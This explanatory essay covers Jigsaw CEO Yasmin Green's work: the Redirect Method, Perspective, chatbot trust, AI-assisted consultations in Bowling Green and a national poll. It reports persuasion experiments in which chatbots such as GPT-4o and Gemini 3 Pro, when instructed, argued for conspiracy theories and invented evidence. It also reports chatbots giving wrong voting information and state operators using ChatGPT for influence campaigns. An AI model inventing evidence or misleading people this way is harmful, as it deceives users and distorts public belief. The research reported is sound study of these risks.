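# Yasmin Green on generative AI, misinformation and public conversation

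## Yasmin Green and the work of Jigsaw

Yasmin Green is the chief executive of Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds technology to address social and political problems such as extremism, censorship and online abuse. She has worked there since its early days and has led it since July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known. Her public comments on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, are mostly about whether it will mislead people or help them understand one another.

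Generative AI that produces text relies on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on huge amounts of text until they can write, summarise and converse. Chatbots such as Google's Gemini run on LLMs. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Someone who shares a fake cure believing it works is still spreading misinformation.

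Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, chose Jared Cohen to run it as a "think / do tank" on technology and geopolitics, Vice reported. Schmidt announced the new name in 2016. Jigsaw was a separate company under Alphabet, Google's parent, for some years before rejoining Google in 2020. Bloomberg CityLab's short biography, *Yasmin Green*, lists her earlier Google jobs in strategy, business development and operations across Europe, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. She was working with the sales teams from Paris when Google asked her to move to New York and help start the new unit, she recalled in TechStuff's *The Story*, a June 2025 podcast interview. By 2016 she was Jigsaw's head of research and development, and in 2022 she took over from Cohen.

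Jigsaw has no revenue line, as Green confirmed in that interview, so it has no sales target. She thinks it is best used on things "that other people aren't doing right now".

In its first years that meant geopolitical threats, a subject Green relates to her own history. She left Iran as a child after the revolution, which brought to power people she calls violent extremists. When she joined the unit, the technology industry generally believed that the internet would be a democratising force and that, despite some difficulties, it was sure to bring people together and connect them to information. Green told TechStuff that she doubted this because plenty of people would have "their own idea about that". She wanted to work on what such people might do with the internet.

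### The Redirect Method

The Islamic State, or ISIS, was a violent movement that recruited online. In 2015, Green's team began to ask whether Jigsaw could use the internet against it. This led to the Redirect Method, which Green explained at *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (2016), a Brookings Institution panel discussion in Washington.

Jigsaw and its partners began by studying ISIS propaganda and interviewing former members and supporters, looking for search terms that would separate sympathisers from people merely following the news. The terms they chose included the group's slogans, respectful names for it, and the names of its media outlets. The outlets mattered because sympathisers distrusted ordinary news. One girl, who had tried to join at 16, told Green that she first heard of ISIS on the BBC and assumed the opposite of the report must be true.

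A person who searched for the listed terms in English or Arabic might see a text advertisement above the results, an image advertisement on another website, or a short video advertisement before a YouTube clip. Moonshot CVE, a start-up that works against violent extremism, wrote the English advertisements, and Quantum Communications wrote the Arabic ones. The advertisements addressed questions that ISIS sympathisers were already asking about the group's religious legitimacy, military strength and record in government, and did so in a non-judgemental tone.

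A click led to YouTube playlists of 116 videos by citizen journalists, imams and defectors. The team had found most of the videos online rather than making them. Some of the creators may never have meant to counter ISIS.

Setting the tone of the advertisements took trial and error. Ross Frenett, Moonshot's co-founder, told the Brookings Institution audience that some drew clicks from more than 10 per cent of viewers and others from less than 1 per cent. Advertisements that were dull or visibly against ISIS did badly, but those that were too subtle about their purpose risked being mistaken for propaganda. Under one video, viewers asked whether it was an advertisement for ISIS.

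Green explained the design by describing another interview, with a girl who had tried to reach ISIS territory at 13. Asked about the beheadings and the enslaved women, the girl said she had not looked at any of that, only at "the stuff I like". Accurate reports were easy to find online, but she had never opened them. Green therefore worked on the assumptions that people choose better when they know more, and that someone has to offer them the information in response to questions they are already asking. Both assumptions recur in her later views on AI.

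The Radicalisation Awareness Network (2023), a European Union body that collects such practices, dates the whole pilot from August 2015 to March 2016. According to Green, the eight-week campaign within it reached 320,000 people, who watched more than half a million minutes of video. That is about a minute and a half per person. She admitted on the panel that Jigsaw could not measure how many people had given up plans to join.

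In *Anwar al-Awlaki*, a profile of the jihadist preacher, the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, objected that reach and minutes watched measure advertising. They do not show that the viewers were on a path to extremism, or that the videos turned anyone away from it. This seems right, and later work has not supplied that evidence. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) describes a review of the method by RAND, an American research institute, after Moonshot had taken it to North America. RAND found that people clicked on the advertisements about as often as is normal in the industry, but it did not assess whether the videos changed anyone's attitudes or behaviour. *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) reviewed 30 evaluations of 25 live campaigns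 of this general kind and still described the evidence for their effectiveness as limited.

A second, weaker criticism draws on an April 2018 review by the Counter Extremism Project of 710 YouTube videos found with Islamist search terms. Only 15 argued against extremism, and nearly all the comments under a popular one from the US State Department praised ISIS. But the group conceded that people persuaded by a video may well not comment, and the State Department is the sort of messenger Green's team had tried to avoid.

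The method spread anyway. YouTube built a version into its search, so that certain keywords bring up a playlist of videos rebutting extremist recruiters. Moonshot has used the method in more than 39 countries.

The moderator of the 2016 panel, Will McCants, also raised what he called the project's "Orwellian tones", because a company close to Google was deciding which ideas to challenge and the US government was applauding. Green replied that the project was about access to information, and that anyone could use the same public videos and advertising tools. When McCants asked whether an ISIS supporter could buy advertisements to do the reverse, she said that Google's rules forbid terrorist advertising. Few people would want that rule changed, but the openness of the tools does not by itself answer McCants's concern, because Google decides who may use them, and Jigsaw and its partners chose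 the search terms and the videos.

### Perspective

Jigsaw's other well-known project, Perspective, dealt with ordinary rudeness. Around 2016, many publishers were closing their comment sections because they could not keep the discussion civil. The New York Times, whose staff reviewed comments carefully, could allow them on only about 10 per cent of its articles, according to *New York Times*, Google's account of the newspaper's problem. Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service meant to make that review faster.

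When a publisher's system sends Perspective a comment, a model trained on comments labelled by human raters returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", along with scores for narrower qualities such as insult, threat and profanity. The publisher then decides whether to hold back everything above some threshold, put the highest-scoring comments at the top of a moderator's queue, or warn the writer before posting. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In recent years it has added what Green calls "bridging attributes", which are scores for qualities that help people who disagree to stay in a conversation.

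Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that Perspective has more than 1,000 partners, works in 18 languages and is used almost two billion times a day. It also credits Perspective with helping the Times triple the number of articles open to comment. That is a gain for readers who want to comment, but the number of articles doesn't measure whether the conversations improved.

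The fullest independent assessment is more critical. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. They object to its definition of toxicity partly because toxic material does not reliably drive people away. In one experiment they cite, removing such material from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. People may keep scrolling through a quarrel that they would never join, so this finding weakens the claim that toxicity repels everyone more than it weakens the case for moderating a newspaper's comments. They also object that the model scores a short text alone, without information about who is speaking to whom, so it cannot distinguish a slur that a group has reclaimed from an attack.

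The errors affect some groups and languages more than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw published that failure and ran a public competition to reduce such bias, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. Later researchers found that Perspective also flagged African-American English too often and missed much hatred directed at minorities. One team found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders could measure these gaps but not explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who the raters were or what instructions they followed.

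Developers of generative AI also used Perspective. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used it to check what their models wrote and to cut harmful text from training data, Jigsaw's engineering lead Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023). Hartmann and colleagues point out that this is circular. If a developer removes everything that Perspective flags, the model is trained on less African-American English and less writing by gay and transgender people. Grading the finished model with Perspective would not reveal the loss, because the tool would repeat the same errors. Jigsaw also retrained the tool without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 per cent.

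The authors add a caution about their own criticism: Jigsaw disclosed more than its competitors did, which left more for critics to find.

As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of service at 31 December. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced, demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and its own mission has changed.

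### From extremism to "voice and choice"

Green had described the new mission on TechStuff the year before. She said that when Jigsaw began its work on radicalisation, experts on Islamism and experts on the internet found it unthinkable that the internet could have anything to do with why someone joined a jihadist group. The connection is now common knowledge. Extremism and hate are "not solved problems", she said, but regulators and large corporate teams work on them, and the field is "very crowded". In her view, a small unit with no sales target should work on problems that get less attention.

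This is a fair account of attention, but it now looks less accurate as an account of effort. Hartmann and colleagues report that since 2024 platforms have cut their moderation staff, loosened their rules and dismantled trust and safety teams, the groups that find, limit and prevent harm on a company's services. Over the same period, European and British laws have given platforms new duties to deal with harmful content. The field may therefore have many rules but too few people to carry them out, and by the end of December it will also have lost one of its most widely used free tools.

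Green's other reason concerns AI itself. She asks whether people would have "voice and choice in the world around them" if "this all goes right" and very powerful AI is everywhere, whereas much public worry is about AI going wrong. She says it is "not inevitable" that voice and choice will come with the intelligence. She had the same doubt about the early internet, that a technology could do everything its makers promised and still leave the people who live with it no freer.

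Put that way, the claim is modest and hard to dispute. Jigsaw's present programme depends on the bolder claim that AI can give people more say. In *Building for Agency in the AI Era*, Jigsaw describes a "deficit in structural agency", the gap between people's wish to shape their world and their ability to do so, and says it believes AI can help close it. Its main example is a month-long public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 2025, in which an LLM sorted and summarised what thousands of residents wanted for their area.

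## Whether chatbots will mislead people or correct them

In July 2025 Foreign Affairs published "AI and the Trust Revolution", an essay by Green and Gillian Tett, an anthropologist and Financial Times columnist who heads King's College, Cambridge. Green and Tett think that much of the trust often said to have collapsed has moved elsewhere, most recently to chatbots. They explained the argument to the journalist Walter Isaacson on PBS that month, in *AI and the Trust Revolution* (2025).

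Green says that people in small societies trusted those they could look in the eye. As societies grew, nobody could know everyone, so people came to rely on leaders and institutions, which she calls vertical trust. The internet then brought distributed trust, in which online platforms help strangers trust each other enough to share a car or rent out a room. Now, Green says, people are starting to trust chatbots, which are private, adapt to their user and answer at any hour.

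Rachel Botsman, who writes about trust, made part of this argument before Green and Tett's essay. She told Time that trust changes form rather than disappearing, and that it was shifting from institutions to "distributed trust". Green and Tett add chatbots to the argument, and some evidence supports them. The Collective Intelligence Project questioned 1,052 people in 68 countries. According to *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 30 per cent more people trusted their chatbot than trusted their elected representative. Trust in politicians is low, though, so chatbots could exceed it without being widely trusted.

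Trust may have declined as well as moved. James Paterson of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes much the same argument as Green and Tett, but he also reports that the share of American adults who think most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent today. If people had simply transferred their trust from institutions to strangers, that share should not have fallen. A passenger in a stranger's car is also relying partly on the company that runs the app. That company is an institution, and so is the company behind a chatbot. Paterson notes that users may distrust the AI industry and still find its chatbots less judgemental than people.

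Tett describes four roles that AI can play. People have usually imagined it as a master that tells them what to do, but it can also be a mate, a mirror of the user, or a moderator that helps people talk to one another. Jigsaw's current work is mostly about the moderator role. The mirror is probably the worst of the four for someone with a false belief, because it would repeat the belief back to them.

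### Authority and authenticity

Green explains why trust shifts mainly by talking about Gen Z, people born roughly between 1997 and 2012. Authority "used to trump everything", she says, but young people increasingly choose whom to believe based on authenticity. If they read a news outlet regularly, they do so because they follow a particular journalist there. They also listen to influencers who look and sound like them, share their references and seem to speak to them one to one. Green adds that these influencers mostly offer opinion and draw on news institutions' investigative reporting. Their audience therefore still depends on those institutions, whether or not it trusts them.

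Tett thinks the change lets a wider range of people join a debate, which may make it more democratic, but also makes difficult policy choices harder to discuss and lets misinformation spread more easily.

Chatbots only partly fit this account. Influencers win trust as individuals with a point of view, whereas Green thinks chatbots win it by seeming to have no side. Both talk to people directly, in familiar words. That may well make people trust them, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

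### The DebunkBot experiment

Isaacson asked Green whether this shift leads to more conspiracy theories. She answered "Yeah, yeah" and immediately brought up DebunkBot, an experiment in which a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes that experiment, which involved 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then gave the model the participant's reasons and told it to argue against the theory as persuasively as it could. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A control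 group talked to the model about something else, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

Participants' belief in the conspiracy theories they had named fell by 21 per cent in the first study and 19 per cent in the second, compared with 1 and 3 per cent in the control groups. The researchers contacted participants from the first study again after ten days and two months, and belief had not recovered. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and the model did not talk them out of it.

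Green accurately described two or three exchanges, a fall in belief of about 20 per cent and an effect that lasted for months. But the 20 per cent is an average, and in the first study nearly three-quarters of the people who had argued with the chatbot still leaned towards their theory afterwards.

Her explanation of the result is weaker. She said people suspect that experts and institutions have an agenda, but "felt the chatbot was neutral". The chatbot had instructions to change people's minds, and the paper does not show that it succeeded because it seemed neutral. Costello, Pennycook and Rand mainly credit the evidence it gave. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and a general rebuttal misses the points that convinced them. A language model can answer those points one by one. The researchers admit that the psychological cause is hard to confirm.

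Some of their other results also fit Green's explanation badly. People with more trust in institutions changed their minds more, but if the chatbot worked because it did not seem like an institution, it should have worked best on people who distrust institutions. The chatbot also worked on people with minimal trust in AI, whose belief fell by about 10 points. *Just the facts*, a further experiment with 1,297 people, varied key features of the conversation across eight versions, and the effect persisted through most of the changes.

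What people should build depends on why chatbots are persuasive. If it's because of the facts they give, a chatbot has to get the facts right, but if it's because they seem neutral, a chatbot that is wrong could persuade people just as well.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubt that many of the most committed conspiracy believers would choose to talk to a chatbot. One of their suggestions is to show AI-written answers to people who search for conspiracy terms. Green's team did something similar with advertisements in the Redirect Method.

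### The same method in reverse

The DebunkBot paper warns that, without safeguards, such models could also persuade people of false things. Green did not repeat this warning in her television interview. The explicit warnings there came from Tett, who spoke of misinformation and the risk that "trust gets abused", and said that neither she nor Green was sugarcoating the dangers. Green herself said little about the risk beyond "Yeah, yeah".

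The case for worrying has become much stronger since then. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each of them a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. The standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised belief by 12 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 13 when it argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

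On television, Green described a chatbot patiently explaining condensation to a believer in chemtrails, the theory that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals for controlling people. One participant in the newer experiments was initially 49 per cent confident in the same theory. GPT-4o agreed with it and invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. After a second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10 per cent.

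People had little sense of which chatbot was misleading them. In the first of the four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, participants thought the misleading chatbot made better arguments and gave them more new information than the debunking one. They rated the two about equally unbiased. Both of these ratings were close to the middle of the scale, so participants didn't see either chatbot as especially neutral, which is another problem for Green's explanation.

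The finding most relevant to her argument is that people who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction. If trust really is shifting to chatbots, they will become more able both to correct people and to mislead them.

The same experiments also give reasons for optimism. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and stayed roughly as good at debunking them. Sometimes it started arguing for a theory, gathered true facts and ended up arguing against it. Some of the misleading effect remained, because selectively chosen true statements can also mislead. Corrections also worked well, but participants received them immediately, which would rarely happen in ordinary life.

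Debunking had a clear advantage over promotion in what people said they would post on social media. After a debunking conversation, the share who said they would post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation promoting the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with three of the four models in that experiment and fell with the fourth.

Whether a chatbot misleads people depends a lot on its developer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested four newer models with their normal safeguards but allowed them to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro usually complied and raised belief by 16 points. Of its claims in favour of the theories, 89 per cent were false, the highest share among the four models. It was also very good at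 debunking, lowering belief by 25 points. The contrast suggests that a company can build a capable model that resists this kind of use, and that Google, Green's employer, had not done so with the model tested. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

Political opinions can't be classed as false in the way most of those conspiracy theories can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much chatbots could change them, on a much larger scale. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On average, a model moved people 9.4 points towards its assigned position on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that a model set up for maximum persuasion would move them 15.9 points. About 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

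The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. In the maximum-persuasion set-up they made 22 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average, and 30 per cent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent. The errors may be only a side effect of making so many claims, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Green is right that chatbots adapt to the individual, but in these experiments giving a model personal information about the user made it only slightly more persuasive, by less than half a point.

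### How accurate chatbots are

In those experiments, researchers told the chatbots to persuade. But most people just ask a chatbot a question, and then the accuracy of the answer is what matters.

Chatbots often give wrong answers to questions about voting. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections in November. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14 per cent of their answers in October about the practicalities of voting were wrong or out of date. The figure was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.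 These error rates are serious because someone given the wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote.

Chatbots have done better with foreign propaganda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One of the latter asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six popular chatbots rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time.

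NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, which is the fairer test because many people would otherwise use search. The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than search engines did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often, although Google's summaries still rejected most of the false stories. Google objected that the questions were unlike normal use and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The objection has some merit, but the context can come very late. Meta AI repeated one false story as though a French magazine had reported it, and its answer included no caveat until the sixth paragraph.

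It is hard to tell whether chatbots are improving. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites an earlier NewsGuard test in which chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year before. The NPR test found a lower failure rate, but it used different questions and scoring. It was also only in English, and other researchers have found that models describe China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese.

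Some political questions have no correct answer to check a chatbot's response against. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for help voting strategically to stop a Republican from becoming mayor. Claude told her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. She had asked for that kind of advice, and it may have been good, but a neutral source would not have picked a candidate.

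Answers can also change without the user knowing. During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day. The traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time (Kulp, 2025). Adam Berinsky, who helps lead an MIT project on how voters use AI, warns voters to be wary of treating AI as a neutral source (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). His warning directly contradicts Green's description. His team also says it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

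### Influence operations

Many people fear that AI will make influence operations, which are organised, concealed attempts to change what a public believes or does, far more powerful. The researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have argued that fears of mass manipulation are overstated, and the persuasion experiments offer a reason to agree. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who spent nine minutes on average discussing politics with a chatbot, and it is unclear how many people would do that without being paid. People may be least willing to have the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best.

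Two recent campaigns fit this more sceptical view. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts in October 2026 that it had linked to Russian and Iranian operators. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to write forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced much of the centre's published research themselves.

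The Iranians invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone seems to have noticed. OpenAI found that campaigns aimed at established news outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI also said that the operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

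OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and it can see only what happens on its own service. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator who ran such a model on their own computer would not show up in OpenAI's reports.

Because the operators of the two campaigns used ChatGPT as a writing assistant, the campaigns also don't show what happens when a chatbot talks to the person it is trying to persuade. The experiments measured this more worrying use. The companies best placed to use chatbots this way on a large scale are those whose chatbots people already use, including Google. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues warn that if developers told their models to mislead the public, the models would comply and probably succeed. Their experiments show that most of the models they tested could do this, but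 are not evidence that any company has told its models to.

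## AI-assisted conversations among large groups

Green's most hopeful claim is that LLMs could help large numbers of people talk to one another. She told PBS that there is no way to bring a hundred thousand people into a single conversation, and that social media "didn't help us have very productive, large conversations". She thinks LLMs could help because they can take in what thousands of people write, sort it and show it back to them. Jigsaw calls this sensemaking. Her main evidence is the 2025 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky.

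### What Could BG Be?

Bowling Green is the seat of Warren County, which has about 150,000 people and is expected to have 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, the judge-executive who heads the county government, wanted to know how residents thought it should handle that growth. But his public meetings drew only eight or nine people, who had usually come to oppose something.

Jigsaw's researchers began by spending time with residents who stayed away from local politics, including students, older people, recent migrants and people just out of prison. They took some to public meetings to see what put them off. Green told TechStuff that one student had thought he couldn't attend a planning meeting because he wasn't a lawyer, but when he went, no lawyers were there. Other residents thought their views didn't matter or that nobody would listen.

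The consultation therefore asked one open question, about what people wanted for Bowling Green in the future, and let them answer anonymously from home. A local firm, Innovation Engine, ran it as "What Could BG Be?" from 14 February to 17 March 2025. The organisers translated material into nine languages and publicised the project at churches, mosques, international supermarkets and basketball games.

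Residents answered on Polis, online software where people submit short statements and vote on other people's. They could agree, disagree or pass, but not reply. Green considers this an advantage because people who disliked an idea could only vote against it or propose a different one, not insult the person who suggested it. Moderators removed statements mainly because they repeated others. By early March, they had reduced the total from about 5,500 to nearly 3,500, according to Horowitz (2025) in *BG 2050*.

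Polis keeps the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Connor (2026) explains in *Computing consensus* that an "agree" counts as 1, a "disagree" as −1 and a pass as 0. A statistical method called principal component analysis compresses the columns into a few dimensions, which gives each participant a position on a map of opinion. The software then groups people who voted similarly and looks for the statements that each group supports.

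Suppose 200 people vote on the statement "Mill Road needs a pavement", and 170 (85 per cent) agree, 14 disagree and 16 pass. Suppose also that Polis has sorted them into a group of 150 and a group of 50. If 130 people in the larger group and 40 in the smaller one agreed, the statement has at least 80 per cent support in both, and it is reasonable to call it common ground. But if all 150 in the larger group and only 20 in the smaller one agreed, the total would still be 85 per cent, even though most of the smaller group did not agree.

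Jigsaw's tool ran after the voting closed. According to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, the tool repeatedly prompts Google's Gemini to identify topics and subtopics and sort the statements into them. Gemini then summarises each subtopic using only the statements in it, and combines those summaries into an overview. The tool calculates levels of agreement from the votes, so Gemini does not need to estimate how popular an idea is.

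Gemini made mistakes in early tests, such as turning one post against sweet treats in kindergarten into a finding that the people of Bowling Green did not want cakes, chocolate or candy. Jigsaw had people review the output, ran a small private trial in the town, and attached citations to each theme so that readers could check it against residents' own words. Green says this means "you actually don't have to trust the AI", but that is true only for readers who follow the citations. The public report, Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, advises readers to verify its conclusions before using them to make decisions.

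### How many people took part, and what they agreed on

The report counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. However, the news site Semafor's *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a "4,000-person" town hall. Albergotti probably confused the number of participants with the number of ideas, since Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas from nearly 8,000 residents.

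Green often points out that this was a thousand times the attendance at an ordinary meeting. But Bowling Green had already held a Polis consultation without an LLM in 2018, in which over 2,000 people cast nearly a quarter of a million votes, according to *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report*. Turnout in 2025 was about four times as high. The publicity campaign probably explains most of the increase, because Gemini was used only after the conversation ended. Green argues that people had to believe Gorman would hear them, and that AI made it possible for him to promise this. That promise may have persuaded some people to join, but nobody has measured how many.

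Her figure of one in ten residents is about right for the city but too high for Warren County. The 2020 census counted about 72,000 people in the city, and 7,890 is 11 per cent of that. But the consultation was open to anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county, and 7,890 is only about 5 per cent of the county's population, or one in 19. Green was careful to say on TechStuff that participation was "the equivalent of" one in ten, but she and Gorman wrote in the Washington Examiner article *Coastal elites talk AI. Middle America puts it to work* that "One in 10 residents joined in". Even one in 19 is a very good turnout for a consultation about planning.

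Green was most impressed that more than half of the roughly 4,000 proposals had near-universal support. She did not say what level of agreement counts as near-universal. The totals work out to about 131 votes per participant and 260 per proposal, so only about 3 per cent of participants voted on the average proposal. The finding therefore means that most proposals each had the support of nearly all of the few hundred people who voted on them, not that 8,000 people agreed on 2,000 proposals.

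Residents could also vote for more parks, better roads and a new museum without deciding which should come first or who should pay. They did not approve everything. A proposed law requiring restaurants to put ketchup sachets in takeaway bags got little support. Some harder subjects came up, including a local Fairness Ordinance, a type of anti-discrimination law. But residents chose the subjects themselves, and the 2018 consultation had already shown that they mostly wanted to talk about things they agreed on.

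Residents also chose whether to take part. Green answers this objection by pointing to the broad publicity campaign, which was meant to reach more than the angry few who attend meetings. It probably did, but the organisers stored no demographic data, and Green confirmed that they did not know how participants were registered to vote. Anonymity may have encouraged shy residents to speak, but it also makes it impossible to check whether the participants were representative of the county's population.

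### What officials did with the results

MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) called government action on the results "the real test". In Jigsaw's survey of local leaders, 90 per cent said they better understood what the community wanted, and the leaders estimated that the report had saved them an average of 28 days of reading. Jigsaw's guide does not give the number of leaders surveyed.

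Eight groups of volunteers, mostly from local businesses and public bodies, then combined the residents' ideas with their own. The result was BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which its organisers presented to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. Its nine priorities include career training, childcare, housing, health and a better riverfront. These are recommendations without budgets. The plan does not link them to particular ideas or votes, so it is hard to tell how the public influenced it.

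The riverfront is Green's example of influence. She told TechStuff that officials had previously heard mostly from opponents of developing it, that more than 75 per cent of participants supported it, and that she thought the work would now speed up. Gorman put support at over 80 per cent in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*. The plan describes the riverfront as one of the city's greatest opportunities and mentions parks and whitewater activities already in development. But Connor's article lists the most popular statements from 2018, and the first supports continuing to develop downtown and the riverfront, with 144 people agreeing and 3 disagreeing. The new consultation gave officials more evidence of support that they could have known about seven years earlier.

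Traffic on Scottsville Road is a less encouraging case. In 2018, 612 people agreed that traffic needed to improve, especially there, and 29 disagreed. The 2025 report again lists the road among the subjects residents raised often. None of the plan's nine priorities mentions it, and the transport proposals are mainly about shuttles for workers, greenways and other alternatives to driving. The county may be dealing with the road separately.

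The plan also recommends working in five-year cycles and repeating this kind of AI-assisted consultation in each. That would give residents a regular chance to ask what happened to their earlier ideas.

### We the People

Jigsaw next tried a national version with the Napolitan Institute, founded by the pollster Scott Rasmussen. In September and October 2025, "We the People" asked 2,409 Americans, including at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts, about freedom and equality. Power 107's *AI polling* reports that a recruitment firm selected participants by sex, age, race and political affiliation to resemble the country, and that all were paid. This avoids much of the self-selection problem in Bowling Green, although participants still had to be willing to complete three rounds.

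The format was more like an interview than Polis is. Participants answered broad questions in their own words, and AI asked follow-up questions based on their answers, according to Berkness (2025) in *AI-Powered Polling Project Seeks to Map American Voices Before 250th Anniversary*. They then read and responded to other people's views. Finally, they saw a map of everyone's opinions and said whether it matched their expectations.

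Before taking part, 40 per cent of participants said they felt heard by fellow Americans. "After just an hour in this virtual conversation, that number jumped to 68%," Green told Albergotti. She suggested this might be the thing to build on, because people need to feel heard and nothing online currently gives them that. The hour seems to be the time each person spent in the conversation, since Napolitan Institute (2025) counted 2,700 participant hours in total. It also reported that 94 per cent felt represented.

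Neither Green nor the organisers have reported a comparison group, so it is impossible to know how much of the rise came from the AI. People might well feel more heard after being paid to give their opinions for an hour and shown thoughtful replies from strangers, even without AI. A better test would include similar people who get the same questions and amount of time, but no AI follow-up questions or summaries, and would survey participants again some weeks later. The DebunkBot researchers used both a control group and later follow-ups.

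Feeling heard is also different from having some influence. Gorman had asked for Bowling Green's ideas and could act on them, but no official had promised to act on the views of the 2,409 people.

The national project produced a "declaration" of 27 American ideals, which Rasmussen presented in Philadelphia on 23 April 2026. In Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026), he wrote that a statement needed approval from the representatives of two-thirds of the districts. Each district had only about five participants, too few to show much about any one district, but most of the statements had over 80 per cent agreement among all participants.

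Many of them would be hard to oppose. The only one that no district opposed was adapted from Martin Luther King's line about judging people by their character rather than the colour of their skin. Others take more of a position, such as the one defining equality as the same opportunity to succeed and "not a guarantee of the same results". At the launch, a woman in the audience asked how the participants would line up on gun control, immigration and the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Rasmussen replied that participants had expected to find no common ground and were shocked by how much there was. This did not answer her question, because people who agree that everyone has basic rights can still disagree about whether owning a gun is one of them.

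Rasmussen concludes that the United States is a "10-10-80 nation", in which small groups on the left and right reject the founding ideals and 80 per cent of people hate the political fighting. He also writes that the results broadly confirm the main themes of his forthcoming book about an out-of-touch elite. The declaration is weak evidence for such a large claim, because it did not require people to settle the questions they fight about.

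### Whether the agreement is real

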